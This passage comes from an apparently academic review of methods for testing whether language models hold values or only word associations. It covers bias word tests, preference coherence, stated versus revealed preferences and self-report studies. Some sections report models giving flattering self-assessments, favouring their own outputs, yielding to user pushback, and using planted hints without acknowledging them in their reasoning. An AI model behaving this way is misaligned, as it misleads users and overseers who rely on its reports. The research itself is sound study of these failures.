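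The link between "black" and weapons fell from 90% to as low as 57.5%, the link to negative adjectives from 100% to 75%, and the link to guilt from 100% to 82.5%. Each figure comes from about 40 prompts, so 57.5% is indistinguishable from chance. That figure also depends on a favourable choice of layers, since replacing layers 5–14 lowered the weapons score only to 70%.

They also fine-tuned the model on 431 examples that treated ambiguous uses of "black" and "white" as racial, which reduced biased pairings to 42.4%. This larger drop is weaker evidence about meaning, because the example answers discussed racial disparities and corporate bias and may have taught the model to be careful about race as well as to notice it.

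### A hidden racial bias, or a colour word?

Sun and colleagues argue that post-training teaches a model to avoid biased answers once it recognises that a prompt is about race. When "black" looks like a colour, this training has no effect and the model's answers are biased. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) makes the stronger, general claim that training teaches models to give unbiased answers but leaves the biased association intact to drive their decisions. Studies in which models judge speakers by their dialect provide separate evidence of hidden racial bias.

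A simpler interpretation is that much of the score concerns the colour. The model may have learned to pair "black" with unpleasant words without any reference to Black people. That part of the score would then not be evidence of a racial attitude.

Kareklas, Brunel and Coulter (2013), in *Judgment is not color blind*, tried to separate colour preference from racial preference in people by giving students one IAT with black and white shapes and another with faces. Both White and African American students favoured white shapes, with mean D scores of 0.58 and 0.36. On the race IAT, White students favoured their own group (0.46) and African American students showed no preference (−0.02). After a statistical adjustment for colour preference, White students favoured their own group by 0.16 and African American students favoured theirs by 0.21. Colour preference could therefore be another explanation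 for why African Americans show no preference for their own group on the race IAT. But the adjustment assumes that feelings about colours affect scores for faces, and feelings about race could also affect scores for colours.

Both interpretations explain why the colour instruction changed nothing and why the score for names was low. Under one, names activate the model's training against bias, and under the other, the unpleasant association was never with Black people. The interpretations differ on whether there is a racial association for the training to suppress.

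Post-training may hide an association, so a base model is a better place to look for one. Wang and colleagues stated each candidate's race in hiring profiles and found only small racial effects in base models. After post-training, models selected Black candidates about 8% more often than White candidates with otherwise identical profiles. The small effects in base models are only weak evidence against a strong anti-Black bias that post-training covers up, because those models hardly responded to qualifications either.

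The insertion experiment leaves open which concept the association is about. After Sun and colleagues inserted the racial reading, the score was still 21 points above chance. Those points could reflect a racial association that the model's training failed to suppress, or they could be left over from the colour reading, because the inserted activations come from the same two words and replace those in only some of the layers. The 26-point fall could also have another cause, since any disturbance that makes answers more random will pull a score of 97% towards 50%. Inserting activations from "Color: black and white" in the same way would be a useful control. If the score stayed near 97%, the racial content of the original activations must have caused the fall.

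The two sides also use "bias" differently. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever someone could plausibly interpret it as racial, whatever the speaker meant. By that standard, a list that pairs "black" with "criminal" is biased even if the model's association was only with the colour, and a user could reasonably object to it. That is a good reason to fix the output, but it doesn't show which concept produced it, and a tester has to know that before attributing a racial attitude to the model.

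### Changing the label

An ambiguous label such as "black" threatens construct validity because a test of racial bias may measure the connotations of the colour instead. The best check is to replace the label with an unambiguous one and see whether the effect persists. If GPT-4 paired "horrible" with "African American" as reliably as with "black", the colour's connotations could not explain the effect.

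The reverse check keeps the word but rules out its racial meaning, as Sun and colleagues did with their colour instruction. The score was 93.6%, so the model needs no reference to race to produce the pattern. Telling the model to consider black and white as racial groups would complete the comparison without changing the labels. Using names alone instead would be less precise because names also suggest age and social class, and some on the list, such as "Theo", only weakly suggest race.

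If the effect disappears with a clear label, the tester still has to find out why. The new label may have removed the irrelevant meaning, or it may have triggered training against bias. Whether a label triggers this training can depend on the particular word. In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026) asked models how far to trust a report from a person with a given description. The models often declined to judge the person's reliability. When they declined in English for people described as "Black", they cited race 65% of the time. In Spanish, they cited race in 70% of such cases for "afrodescendiente" but never for "negro". A tester should therefore try several clear labels, including some that don't prompt the model to mention race, and run them on the base model as well.

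"Light" and "dark" have the same problem as "black" and "white". *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024) gives an example of a skin-tone test in which the model has to write "light" or "dark" after words such as "beautiful" and "horrific". The prompt never mentions skin, so a model could pair "dark" with "horrific" because it associates "dark" with night or danger. "Light-skinned person" and "dark-skinned person" would be better labels, and a tester could compare the results with those for "light room" and "dark room" to see how much of the effect has nothing to do with people.

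## Does consistency show that a model holds a value?

Once a tester knows which concept an association is about, they need to find out whether the model has a preference that holds across situations. Researchers usually change a question and check whether the model's answers stay consistent. They often do, but how consistent they are depends on how the tester asks. Even perfect consistency would not show that the model holds a value, because an association can be just as consistent.

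In a consistency test, a model's answers should stay the same when irrelevant features change (stability) and should change when the value at stake changes (responsiveness).

*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) includes a dilemma that illustrates both. In a psychiatric emergency, a doctor must recommend either holding a patient against their will or discharging them. A hold may keep the patient safe, but it overrides their wishes. The table shows what to expect from a model that values the patient's safety.

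| Change to the case | Expected effect on the recommendation |
|---|---|
| The two options swap places | None |
| The description uses different words with the same meaning | None |
| The evidence of danger becomes stronger | A hold becomes more likely |
| The evidence of danger becomes weaker | A hold becomes less likely |
| The hold itself would put the patient at serious risk | A hold becomes less likely |

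A model that had only learned to write "hold" after "psychiatric emergency" would recommend a hold in every version, so its answers would be perfectly stable but not at all responsive. Stability is easier to test because anyone can reorder two options, whereas testing responsiveness requires judging how much the answer should change.

### The case that coherent choices reveal values

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Utility Engineering* that language models have values in a meaningful sense because their choices are coherent. They tested 23 models on 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed a model two outcomes at a time and asked which state of the world it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked about each pair 20 times, ten times in each order.

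A model's preferences are coherent if they are complete and transitive. They are complete if, for any two outcomes, the model prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if, whenever the model prefers x to y and y to z, it also prefers x to z. A model with coherent preferences behaves as if it had a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the model prefers.

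Real choices are noisy, so Mazeika and colleagues used a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

probability of choosing x over y = Φ((μx − μy) ÷ √(σx² + σy²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability and gives 50% when the two means are equal. Suppose a fall in poverty has a mean utility of 1.0 and a kayak has 0.2, each with a variance of 0.32. The difference between the means is 0.8, and the square root of the summed variances is also 0.8. Dividing the first by the second gives 1, so the predicted probability is Φ(1), or about 84%, and the model should choose the fall in poverty in about 17 of 20 trials. The researchers adjust the means and variances until such predictions match the observed choices as closely as possible, then check the fitted utilities on pairs they left out.

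For GPT-4o, the utilities correctly predicted 92.0% of these choices, compared with 50.3% for a simulated model that answered at random. Cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, made up less than 1% of sampled triples in the largest models. Random strict preferences would produce cycles in a quarter of triples. Models that scored higher on a general knowledge test also had more coherent preferences (r = 0.76).

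These results are strong evidence that large models don't choose at random. They are weaker evidence of values, because any rule that scores every outcome and picks the higher score will produce transitive choices. For example, a model could learn from co-occurrence in its training text to always choose the option people write about most warmly. Its choices would have no cycles, and a utility function would predict them very well.

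Mazeika and colleagues reply that utilities have far more structure than simple biases. Their best evidence is that, in more capable models, the utility of a gamble was closer to the average utility of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. A preference for pleasant words would not explain this, since "a 10% chance of $100" and "a 90% chance of $100" are about equally pleasant to read. But the result could also reflect the models' knowledge of how a rational person would value a gamble.

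The method also hides instability caused by the order of the options. If a model always answers "A", each outcome wins ten of the 20 trials, and the method fits utilities as if the model were indifferent. This is a reasonable interpretation, but it means that a model can have coherent utilities even if the order of the options decided many of its individual answers.

### Changing the format, and allowing a neutral answer

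In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reached a much more sceptical conclusion about models' cultural values. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Reversing the order of the answer scale, or asking for a number instead of the full answer, often changed the answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

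The comparison lacks a control. People's survey answers also depend on the format, but the human figure measures differences between countries, not how much the same people's answers would change with a different questionnaire. The comparison therefore shows that an error from the format could easily look like a cultural difference, but not that models are less stable than people.

Khan and colleagues also asked models to judge cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to express contrasting cultural values. Requiring the model to give reasons before its rating had a large effect on its preference between long-term and short-term orientation (0.770 on their measure), but almost none on its preference about hierarchy (0.015). Whether this counts as inconsistency is debatable. Asking for reasons doesn't change the letters, but it gives the model more opportunity to consider them, and a person's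 considered judgement can differ from a quick one without either being arbitrary.

Khan and colleagues challenge Mazeika and colleagues most directly on the value of human lives. Mazeika and colleagues had calculated how many lives in one country a model would trade for lives in another, and reported that GPT-4o values lives in the United States below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries. It favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, but chose the neutral answer for every pair on a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle.

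The neutral answers make it hard to argue that GPT-4o has a settled view about whose lives matter more, but they don't show that its forced choices were meaningless. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that models deny ranking lives when asked directly, and a model could learn that answer in post-training without losing the association behind its other choices. GPT-4o's forced choices also favored some countries over others, which they shouldn't have done if it were completely indifferent.

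A very weak association could decide a forced choice between equal numbers of people. Saying that a model has an exchange rate between lives is a stronger claim, because it implies that the model would let more people die to save fewer from a favoured country. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings and did not calculate exchange rates, so their experiment doesn't test that claim directly. A better test would keep the neutral option but offer groups of different sizes. A model that values all lives equally should then choose the larger group, wherever its members live.

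### Making one option better

Khan and colleagues mostly tested stability, while Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested responsiveness in *Incoherent Values?*, using outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list. For each of 100 outcomes, they used seven versions in which the feature that makes the outcome desirable grows steadily stronger. For a medical discovery, for example, the versions might range from slight relief of symptoms to a complete cure. They compared each version with 30 other outcomes, asking about each pair 20 times.

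If a model prefers a partial cure to a kayak, it should also prefer a complete cure to the kayak. So as the outcome improves, the model should choose it at least as often. Ajayi and colleagues counted how often this held across all seven versions. The table shows their results for three sizes of GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, with and without reasoning before the answer.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
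|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped at every size, and the smallest model with reasoning did better than the largest without it. Larger models did not reliably do better, which contradicts the claim that coherence simply grows with scale.

The measure is too strict in some cases and too lenient in others. A sequence fails if the model chooses the fourth version 50% of the time and the fifth 48%, though such a small dip might not matter. But if the model never chooses any of the seven versions, the sequence passes, because a rate that stays at zero never falls. Ajayi and colleagues therefore also looked at overall trends.

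Their results are compatible with the low rate of cycles in the earlier study. Three outcomes drawn at random from a list of 500 will usually differ a lot in desirability, so a model can rank them easily. Neighbouring versions of one outcome are much closer in desirability. A model could reliably rank curing a disease above receiving a kayak and still be erratic about small improvements to the cure. This would be enough to attribute a rough preference to the model, but not the precise trade-offs that exchange rates require.

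### Ratings, choices and free answers

The studies so far mostly vary one kind of question. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) compared different kinds of question, using 5,144 situations from four collections of everyday, moral and AI-related dilemmas. The study tested 35 configurations of openly available models, 15 of them base models. Each model rated possible responses one at a time, from "not like me at all" to "very much like me", then chose between responses in pairs, with each pair shown in both orders. It also wrote its own answer without seeing the alternatives.

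Only 17 configurations gave enough usable ratings and choices to compare. In ten of these, ratings reliably predicted choices across the four collections, with a median agreement of about 73%, compared with 50% by chance. Ties in the ratings counted as half agreement, which pulls the figure towards 50%. In the other seven, ratings and choices also agreed more often than chance in every collection, but each configuration failed at least one of the study's criteria, such as the required share of usable answers.

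Chetvergov and colleagues also used each model's answers to rank ten basic values, such as security and benevolence, from psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory. The median rank correlation was 0.73 between ratings and choices, 0.43 between ratings and free answers, and 0.50 between choices and free answers. A model's questionnaire answers would therefore be a poor guide to the values it expresses in its own writing.

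Some of this gap may come from the measurement. Ratings and choices concern the same prewritten responses, so both rankings use the same value labels. For free answers, software has to identify the values in new text, and the main scoring method found no value in almost half of the answers. Chetvergov and colleagues treat these correlations as exploratory for this reason.

One case shows how a model's answers can differ across the three tasks. GLM-4.7, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was given a situation with five possible responses. When it rated them separately, it gave the highest score, 4.5 out of 6, to focusing on personal growth and building a support network. When it compared them in pairs, it chose a different response in all eight comparisons that included it, even against the one it had rated highest. When it wrote its own answer, it recommended a divorce attorney, a plan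 and resources to "regain control".

GLM-4.7 chose the same response regardless of the order of the options, but this choice contradicts its ratings, because it had rated that response lower. Its free answer doesn't clearly contradict the choice or the ratings, since someone can both see a lawyer and build a support network. The three questions were also slightly different. The rating question was how similar a response was to the model's own thoughts, the choice question was what it would do or endorse, and the last question was what should be done. A person could answer these differently without changing their mind. GLM-4.7 also gave usable answers to only 53% of the choice questions overall, so this case illustrates the problem but is weak evidence about the model's values in general.

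### Option order and a model's own answers

Option order affected choices in all 18 configurations with enough data to test it. Option A received between 39% and 66% of answers, with ten configurations leaning towards A and eight leaning away from it. A tester who used only one order could mistake this effect for a preference about the content. Using both orders removes the average effect, but the tester should also report how often the answer changed, because a model that switches whenever the options swap places has not shown a preference between them.

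Chetvergov and colleagues then paired each model's free answer with the prewritten responses. A comparison scored +1 if the model chose its own answer in both orders, −1 if it chose the prewritten response in both, and 0 if its choice depended on the order. All 17 configurations that met the criteria preferred their own answers, with a median score of 0.79. A model would get this score if, for example, it chose its own answer in 85% of comparisons, chose the prewritten response in 6%, and switched with the order in 9%.

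Models' preference for their own answers was the strongest pattern in the study, but it does not necessarily show that they stand by their values. A model might prefer its own answer because it addresses the situation more fully than a prewritten alternative. In three of the four collections, the prewritten responses offered only two courses of action, while the free answer could combine them or find a third. A model might also prefer its own answer because the wording is familiar. The preference also appeared in models whose free answers expressed quite different values from their ratings and choices.

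A tester could separate these explanations by asking another model to reword the free answer and to write an equally detailed answer that favours a competing value. If the original model still chose the answer with its own priorities, its preference would be for the content and not just the style.

### When "depends" is an allowed answer

Researchers distinguish a model's stated preferences, which it gives when asked in the abstract, from its revealed preferences, which are inferred from its choices in concrete scenarios. A model might rank honesty above privacy when asked in the abstract, then conceal a fact in a scenario to protect someone's privacy. Comparing two rankings of the same values avoids the mismatched percentages in Andric's study.

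*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared the stated and revealed preferences of 24 models across 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and justice. It measured stated preferences by asking models to compare two values directly, and revealed preferences by giving them 3,000 dilemmas about AI. In some versions, models had to pick a side, while in others they could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends".

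Allowing neutral answers changed the results considerably. When Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had to pick a side in both tasks, its two rankings correlated at about 0.2. When it could answer neutrally in the abstract comparisons but still had to choose in the dilemmas, the correlation rose to about 0.7. When neutral answers were allowed in both tasks, many models' correlations fell to around zero or below.

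Mahajan and colleagues discarded neutral answers before ranking the values, because a ranking needs clear winners and losers. Suppose a model compares honesty with other values in 100 questions. It answers "Depends" 90 times and favours honesty in eight of the other ten. Without the neutral answers, honesty wins 80% of the time. A model that favoured honesty in 80 of 100 questions and never answered "Depends" would get the same score, although it is far more committed to honesty.

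The rise to 0.7 means that when Llama stated a definite preference, its forced choices tended to match that preference. This is real consistency, but it covers only the comparisons where Llama stated one. Across all 24 models, the share of stated answers that were neutral ranged from 48% to 100%.

The fall towards zero is just as easy to misread. Some models answered neutrally in nearly every dilemma, which left few choices for ranking 16 values. A ranking based on so few choices will be mostly noise, and two noisy rankings will not correlate even if the model has firm values. "Depends" may also be the right answer. Someone who cares about both honesty and privacy has good reason not to say which matters more before hearing the details. If a model answered "depends" in both tasks, its answers would agree, but this method would discard that agreement.

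Mahajan and colleagues also tested whether the stated rankings could guide choices by putting each model's own ranking in its instructions before it faced the dilemmas. Agreement between the stated ranking and the one inferred from the model's choices rose for a few models but fell for many, and it fell consistently for Claude models. A list of 16 priorities may be a poor instruction because it doesn't explain how to apply them to a particular case. But the result is evidence against treating the stated ranking as a summary of what was already guiding the choices.

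Researchers also disagree somewhat about which choices reveal a preference. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) object in *AI Revealed Preferences* that hypothetical dilemmas have no consequences for the model, so its choices in them are closer to stated preferences. They had 20 models choose between two tasks and then do the one they chose. Models tended to avoid questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. This feature lowered a question's score by 310 points on the Elo scale used in chess ratings, which implies that a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time. More capable models had fewer cycles in their preferences, as Mazeika and colleagues had found with hypothetical outcomes.

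A choice is less hypothetical when the model has to do the task it chooses, although it is unclear whether the model gives anything up by doing one task rather than another. A coherent preference also may not motivate a model in other work. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) describes a gap between fitted utilities and behaviour.

### Clinical decisions that pass both halves

Chandak and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for consistency, because they tested stability and responsiveness on the same cases. Their 50 clinical dilemmas, including the one about the psychiatric hold, involve conflicts among four principles of medical ethics: respecting the patient's wishes, acting in the patient's interest, avoiding harm, and treating people justly. Twelve models each answered every case ten times. A typical model made the same recommendation at least nine times out of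 ten in 82% of cases.

They then rewrote the sentences that expressed the ethical considerations and tested three models on the rewritten cases. Rewording that kept the meaning changed fewer than 9% of decisions on average, even when it replaced every word. Repeating the original cases changed 3%. When the new sentences reversed the ethical considerations, 23% of decisions changed. A fixed response to surface wording would not produce this pattern.

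When Chandak and colleagues removed the instruction to choose, about 99% of responses still recommended one of the two options. GPT-4o had chosen the neutral answer every time when comparing lives, so whether a model takes sides seems to depend heavily on the task. Chandak and colleagues' prompt told models to act as an experienced physician advising a patient, and a physician is supposed to make a recommendation. The decisions might therefore come from the role and not carry over to other roles.

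It is hard to say whether 23% is a lot. Some decisions should stay the same after the reversal because other facts in the case still support them, but nobody specified in advance how many. A rate of change also doesn't show whether each decision moved in the direction the new considerations favoured. A stronger test would be to predict the direction for every case and count the correct predictions.

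Stable decisions also did not show which values lay behind them. To infer a model's priorities, Chandak and colleagues labelled how each option affected the four principles and estimated which principles best explained the model's choices. When other physicians relabelled the cases, the top priority inferred from the same decisions changed for six of the 12 models, and the full ranking changed for ten. For many of these models, reporting what they recommend is therefore safer than naming the principle they put first.

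### Consistent associations and conflicting values

An association can be very consistent. For example, GPT-4's pairing of "disabled" with unpleasant words barely changed between Bai and colleagues' versions of the word test. This pairing is more stable than most of the preferences in the studies above, but a strong learned link between the words would be enough to produce it.

An association can also produce responsiveness, though less easily. A tester who makes the psychiatric patient more dangerous will usually add words that often appear near "hold" in medical texts. The model could then recommend a hold because of those words rather than out of concern for safety. The tester can check for this by writing versions in which the wording and the facts support different recommendations. One version might describe threats and weapons at length, then explain that they belong to a film script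 the patient is writing. Another might include a single understated detail that makes the danger real. If the recommendation follows the facts in both, an association between words is a much less likely explanation, although the model could still be applying a norm it has learned.

Inconsistent answers don't show that a model lacks a value. A doctor who cares about both safety and liberty may recommend a hold for one patient and discharge for another who seems very similar, or be unable to decide. The 25 physicians in the clinical study often disagreed, and in 24 of the 50 cases neither option won more than 70% of their votes. Few people would conclude that they have no values. Each physician answered each case only once, so the study can't show whether an individual doctor would be less consistent than a model.

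A tester can distinguish a conflict between values from noise by gradually varying the strength of the evidence for one side. Suppose a model recommends a hold in half of its answers when the danger is moderate. If it holds both values, stronger evidence of danger should raise that share towards 100%, and weaker evidence should lower it towards zero. If the answers are noise, the share should stay near half however strong the evidence is.

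## Does endorsement show that a model holds a value?

A model that pairs "wedding" with "Julia" may reject the pairing when asked about it. The rejection could be evidence that the pairing was only an association, but the model may also reject it because the question hints that something is wrong, or because its training rewarded replies of that kind. Models are also poor at predicting their own behaviour, so a model's stated endorsement is weak evidence of a value unless the tester can exclude these explanations.

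### Having an association without accepting it

In 2006, the psychologists Bertram Gawronski and Galen Bodenhausen proposed that two processes produce people's evaluations. Seeing an elderly driver might activate an association between old age and slowness. The observer can then accept or reject the claim "this driver is slow," depending on whether it fits their other beliefs. Rejecting the claim doesn't necessarily deactivate the association, so people can have an association without believing what it suggests. On this theory, implicit measures mainly reflect activated associations, while explicit measures reflect the claims people accept.

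If implicit attitudes are associations, argument should have little direct effect on them. As Stammers (2017) explains in *A Patchier Picture Still*, an association should weaken only when someone repeatedly encounters one concept without the other, or paired with something different. A single sentence should therefore not be enough to weaken it.

Albarracín, Hart and McCulloch, in *Associating Versus Proposing or Associating What We Propose*, doubt that associating and proposing are different kinds of process. They treat a proposition as an association in which order matters. "Dogs chase cats" means something different from "cats chase dogs", whereas "salt" and "pepper" bring each other to mind in either order. Their view may suit language models, because the same network produces both a word pairing and any later judgment about it.

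### Attitudes that respond to reasons

Mandelbaum (2014) argues in *Attitude, Inference, Association* that implicit attitudes are unconscious beliefs. On his account, a biased person believes that Black men are dangerous, rather than merely linking Black men with danger, and can draw inferences from that belief. His test is whether argument changes the attitude. In one experiment he cites, people read either strong or weak arguments for hiring more African American professors. The strong arguments were that it would bring better professors and smaller classes, while the weak ones were that it would make the university look trendy. Both sets mentioned African American professors equally often, but people who read the strong arguments had more favourable scores on the Implicit Association Test afterwards.

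Associations could still explain this result, because the strong arguments may have linked African American professors with more appealing things, such as smaller classes rather than trendiness. Another experiment is harder to explain this way. Participants learned to dislike a stranger, then learned that the stranger disliked someone else. On an implicit measure, the participants tended to favour that other person, although two negative associations should have made the person seem worse.

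Levy, in *Implicit attitudes and moral responsibility*, accepts that bare associations cannot explain such results, but he thinks implicit attitudes respond to reasons too erratically to be beliefs. For example, the label "not poison" makes people uneasy, as if the "not" were missing. He calls them "patchy endorsements", meaning that they represent something as true and play a role in some inferences but not others. Despite the name, a person can have a patchy endorsement and reject it on reflection.

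Stammers replies that some ordinary beliefs are as patchy as implicit attitudes, so there is no clear boundary between them. She cites a study in which a single sentence calling one fictional tribe peaceful and another savage affected IAT scores as much as 240 trials of paired words. A later sentence that swapped the descriptions only partly changed the scores. The attitudes therefore responded to a sentence's meaning but resisted correction.

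Each account suggests a test for language models. A prompt could make claims about two invented towns, Arden and Belmar, and then ask the model to pair each word in a list with one of the towns. The predictions in the table are inferences from research on people.

| If the pairing reflects | The prompt says Arden's residents are "not dishonest" | A strong argument in Arden's favour replaces a weak one with similar wording | The prompt repeats "Arden" beside unpleasant words |
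|---|---|---|---|
| An association | The model still pairs Arden with words such as "thief" | No change | Arden receives more unpleasant words |
| A belief | The model stops pairing Arden with such words | Arden receives more pleasant words | No change, unless the repetition is evidence |
| A patchy endorsement | The model may miss the "not" | The pairings change for some arguments only | Arden may receive more unpleasant words |

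Even a belief-like result would not show that the model holds a value, because factual knowledge also responds to negation and argument. A test for a value must use an argument about how people should be treated, while keeping the facts about the towns the same.

### Reasoning before sorting words

Letting a model reason before it answers gives it a chance to reject an association. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Apsel and Jones ran the Word Association Test with and without reasoning. They tested 15 stereotypes for which Bai and colleagues had found consistent bias, with 50 word lists per stereotype in each condition. As before, a score of 1 means a perfectly stereotyped list.

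| Model | How reasoning was added | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | A different model (o3 instead of GPT-4.1) | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | A setting | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | A setting | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | "Let's think step by step" in the prompt | 0.462 | 0.461 |

The average fell by more than two-thirds for GPT and Claude, but the changes for Gemini and Llama were not statistically significant. Only Claude and Gemini provide a clean comparison. GPT-4.1 and o3 may differ in much more than reasoning. Llama's prompt still told it not to include any additional text, so it may not have reasoned at all.

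Claude's scores fell much more for some stereotypes than for others. The score for gender and career dropped from 0.995 to 0.028, and the score for race and guilt from 0.978 to 0.160. The disability score fell only from 0.937 to 0.528, the age score barely changed (0.904 to 0.887), and the skin tone score stayed at 0.998. Apsel and Jones suggest that skin tone was unaffected because "light" and "dark" have other meanings. Gemini's score fell significantly only for age, from 0.868 to 0.104. GPT's age score was higher with reasoning (0.752) than without it (0.467).

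In a second experiment, Apsel and Jones checked whether reasoning weakens associations in general. They chose words that people rate as neutral but that often appear near positive or negative words. For example, "restore" often appears near words such as "health", and "cause" near words such as "damage". The models had to pair these neutral words with pleasant words like "joy" and unpleasant ones like "greed". Without reasoning, the models tended to pair words like "restore" with pleasant words and words like "cause" with unpleasant ones. Reasoning did not significantly change this tendency in any model, and the scores for Claude and GPT rose slightly.

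### A value at work, or a familiar test?

Reasoning therefore doesn't seem to make models rely less on co-occurrence in general. Two explanations remain for the fall in social bias. Claude may hold a value, such as treating groups equally, that it can apply when it has time to reason. Or reasoning may help it recognise a well-known stereotype test and give the answer that training rewarded. The second experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because nobody considers it unfair to pair "joy" with "restore", so under either one the model has nothing to correct.

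The differences between topics slightly favour recognition. Gender and career is among the most familiar examples of bias, and Claude's score for it fell almost to zero. A general commitment to equal treatment should also cover age and disability. Claude may not have taken the age list to be about people, since "old" can also describe shoes or bread. That explanation is less plausible for disability, where the labels were "abled" and "disabled".

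Claude also overcorrected on some topics. With reasoning, it assigned words about power to women more often than to men (−0.247), and its score for weight moved from −0.131 to −0.719, meaning it mostly paired "fat" with pleasant words. A model that aimed for balance would score near zero. Reversing a stereotype could express a different value, such as wanting to counter prejudice, but it could also result from training against the stereotyped answer.

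Apsel and Jones did not analyse what the models wrote while reasoning, but they recommend doing so. Claude might have written that the list looked like a bias test, or that a name is not evidence of a person's career. Such text would help, but it can leave out what determined the answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers planted hints in prompts. The models used the hints but usually did not acknowledge them in their reasoning.

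A prejudice invented for the prompt would be a better test. The prompt could quote gossip that people from Arden are thieves and then give the model a word list. If reasoning reduced the stereotyped pairings here too, it couldn't be because the model recognized a famous test. The model might still be following a general rule it learned in training, such as not judging people by their group. But a dispositional account would count even a learned rule as a value if it also guided the model's choices in unrelated tasks.

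### Why a model's approval can mislead

Like people, models often choose the answer that makes them look good. The survey *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) reports that models avoid claiming less desirable values, such as hedonism, when asked directly but reveal them when prompted indirectly.

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) measured how much models can change their answers to a personality questionnaire to look good. They had nine models answer as 50 invented characters, either honestly or so as to make the best possible impression. When the models rated statements one at a time, the instruction to make a good impression moved all five personality traits in the desirable direction in every model. When the models instead chose which of two about equally desirable statements fitted the character better, only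 4 of the 45 shifts remained significant.

The models were told to make a good impression, so the experiment shows how easily they can do so but doesn't measure how often they do it unprompted. The paired format also recovered the characters' intended traits somewhat less accurately. Still, paired choices would improve questions about endorsement. Almost any assistant will say that it endorses treating people equally. The approved answer is less obvious when the assistant must choose between equal treatment and another respectable principle, such as giving priority to those in greatest need.

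A model may also agree with whatever the questioner seems to think. Okada and colleagues describe this as a close relative of socially desirable answering, with the approval coming from one user instead of society. When Hills asked GPT-4o "Could you be wrong?" about its stereotyped list, the question suggested that the list was faulty. A tester should therefore ask the same question about a balanced list. Suppose a model withdraws 90% of its stereotyped lists but also 70% of its balanced ones. Most of the withdrawals would then be responses to the question, and only the 20-point difference would be evidence that the model objects to the stereotype.

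Models also tend to favour work they believe is their own. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that all ten models it tested scored texts higher when a label named them as the author than when it named another model. Compared with the scores they gave without labels, most models both raised scores for texts labelled as their own and lowered scores for texts labelled as another model's. According to *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), models are more lenient about actions presented as their own, especially ones they have just generated. Removing the label may therefore not remove the bias if the model can still recognise its answer, and the models that Chetvergov and colleagues tested did prefer their own free answers.

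Another problem with asking a model to revise its answer is that the request often describes the answer the tester wants. In an example from *Explaining Intrinsic Moral Self-Correction with Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), the user asks for a version that is "clear, respectful, and non-toxic". A better second answer shows that the model can follow this instruction, but not whether it objected to the first one.

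Studies of models' internal activity during such revisions have reached different conclusions. The same paper found that the request shifts this activity along interpretable directions. *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025) nevertheless calls the correction superficial, citing evidence that it does not significantly reduce the immorality that researchers detect in a model's internal states. Training may link judgement and revision more closely. In *Learning to Diagnose and Correct Moral Errors in Large Language Models* (2026), a model that had learned to diagnose a moral error before correcting it relied on the diagnosis when writing the correction.

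### How well do models know their own dispositions?

Endorsing a principle often comes with a claim about oneself, such as "I don't give in to pressure". In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested such claims as predictions. One of their nine evaluations measured how often a model abandons a correct answer in each academic subject when a user pushes back. The model had to predict these rates. The table shows how well different predictions matched the behaviour of 12 models or model versions across all the evaluations.

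| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, asked about capable AI agents in general, with the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, with the same questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

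Models predicted their own behaviour better when they saw the questions, but they did no better when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. Asking models about themselves mainly made their answers more flattering. When given only a description, they estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour to be 15 percentage points lower than a generic agent's. Larger, more recent models did not do detectably better, although the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a small improvement.

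Self-reports did no better on two evaluations that involved following policies over long tasks, with correlations of 0.01 and 0.08. Most of the measurable variation on these evaluations was specific to each model, so the low correlations can't be explained by all models behaving alike. The difficulty of forecasting long tasks may explain part of the failure.

Questionnaires designed for people could make models look worse at self-report than they are. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) therefore uses 300 items written about things language models do, such as adding unnecessary disclaimers. The models' answers were consistent, but their average correlation with human ratings of the models' behaviour was only 0.09 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.18). Models were better at reporting how wordy they are (0.40). For responsiveness,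 self-reports agreed much more with ratings by other language models (0.53) than with ratings by people (0.18), so having one model confirm another's account of itself is a poor check.

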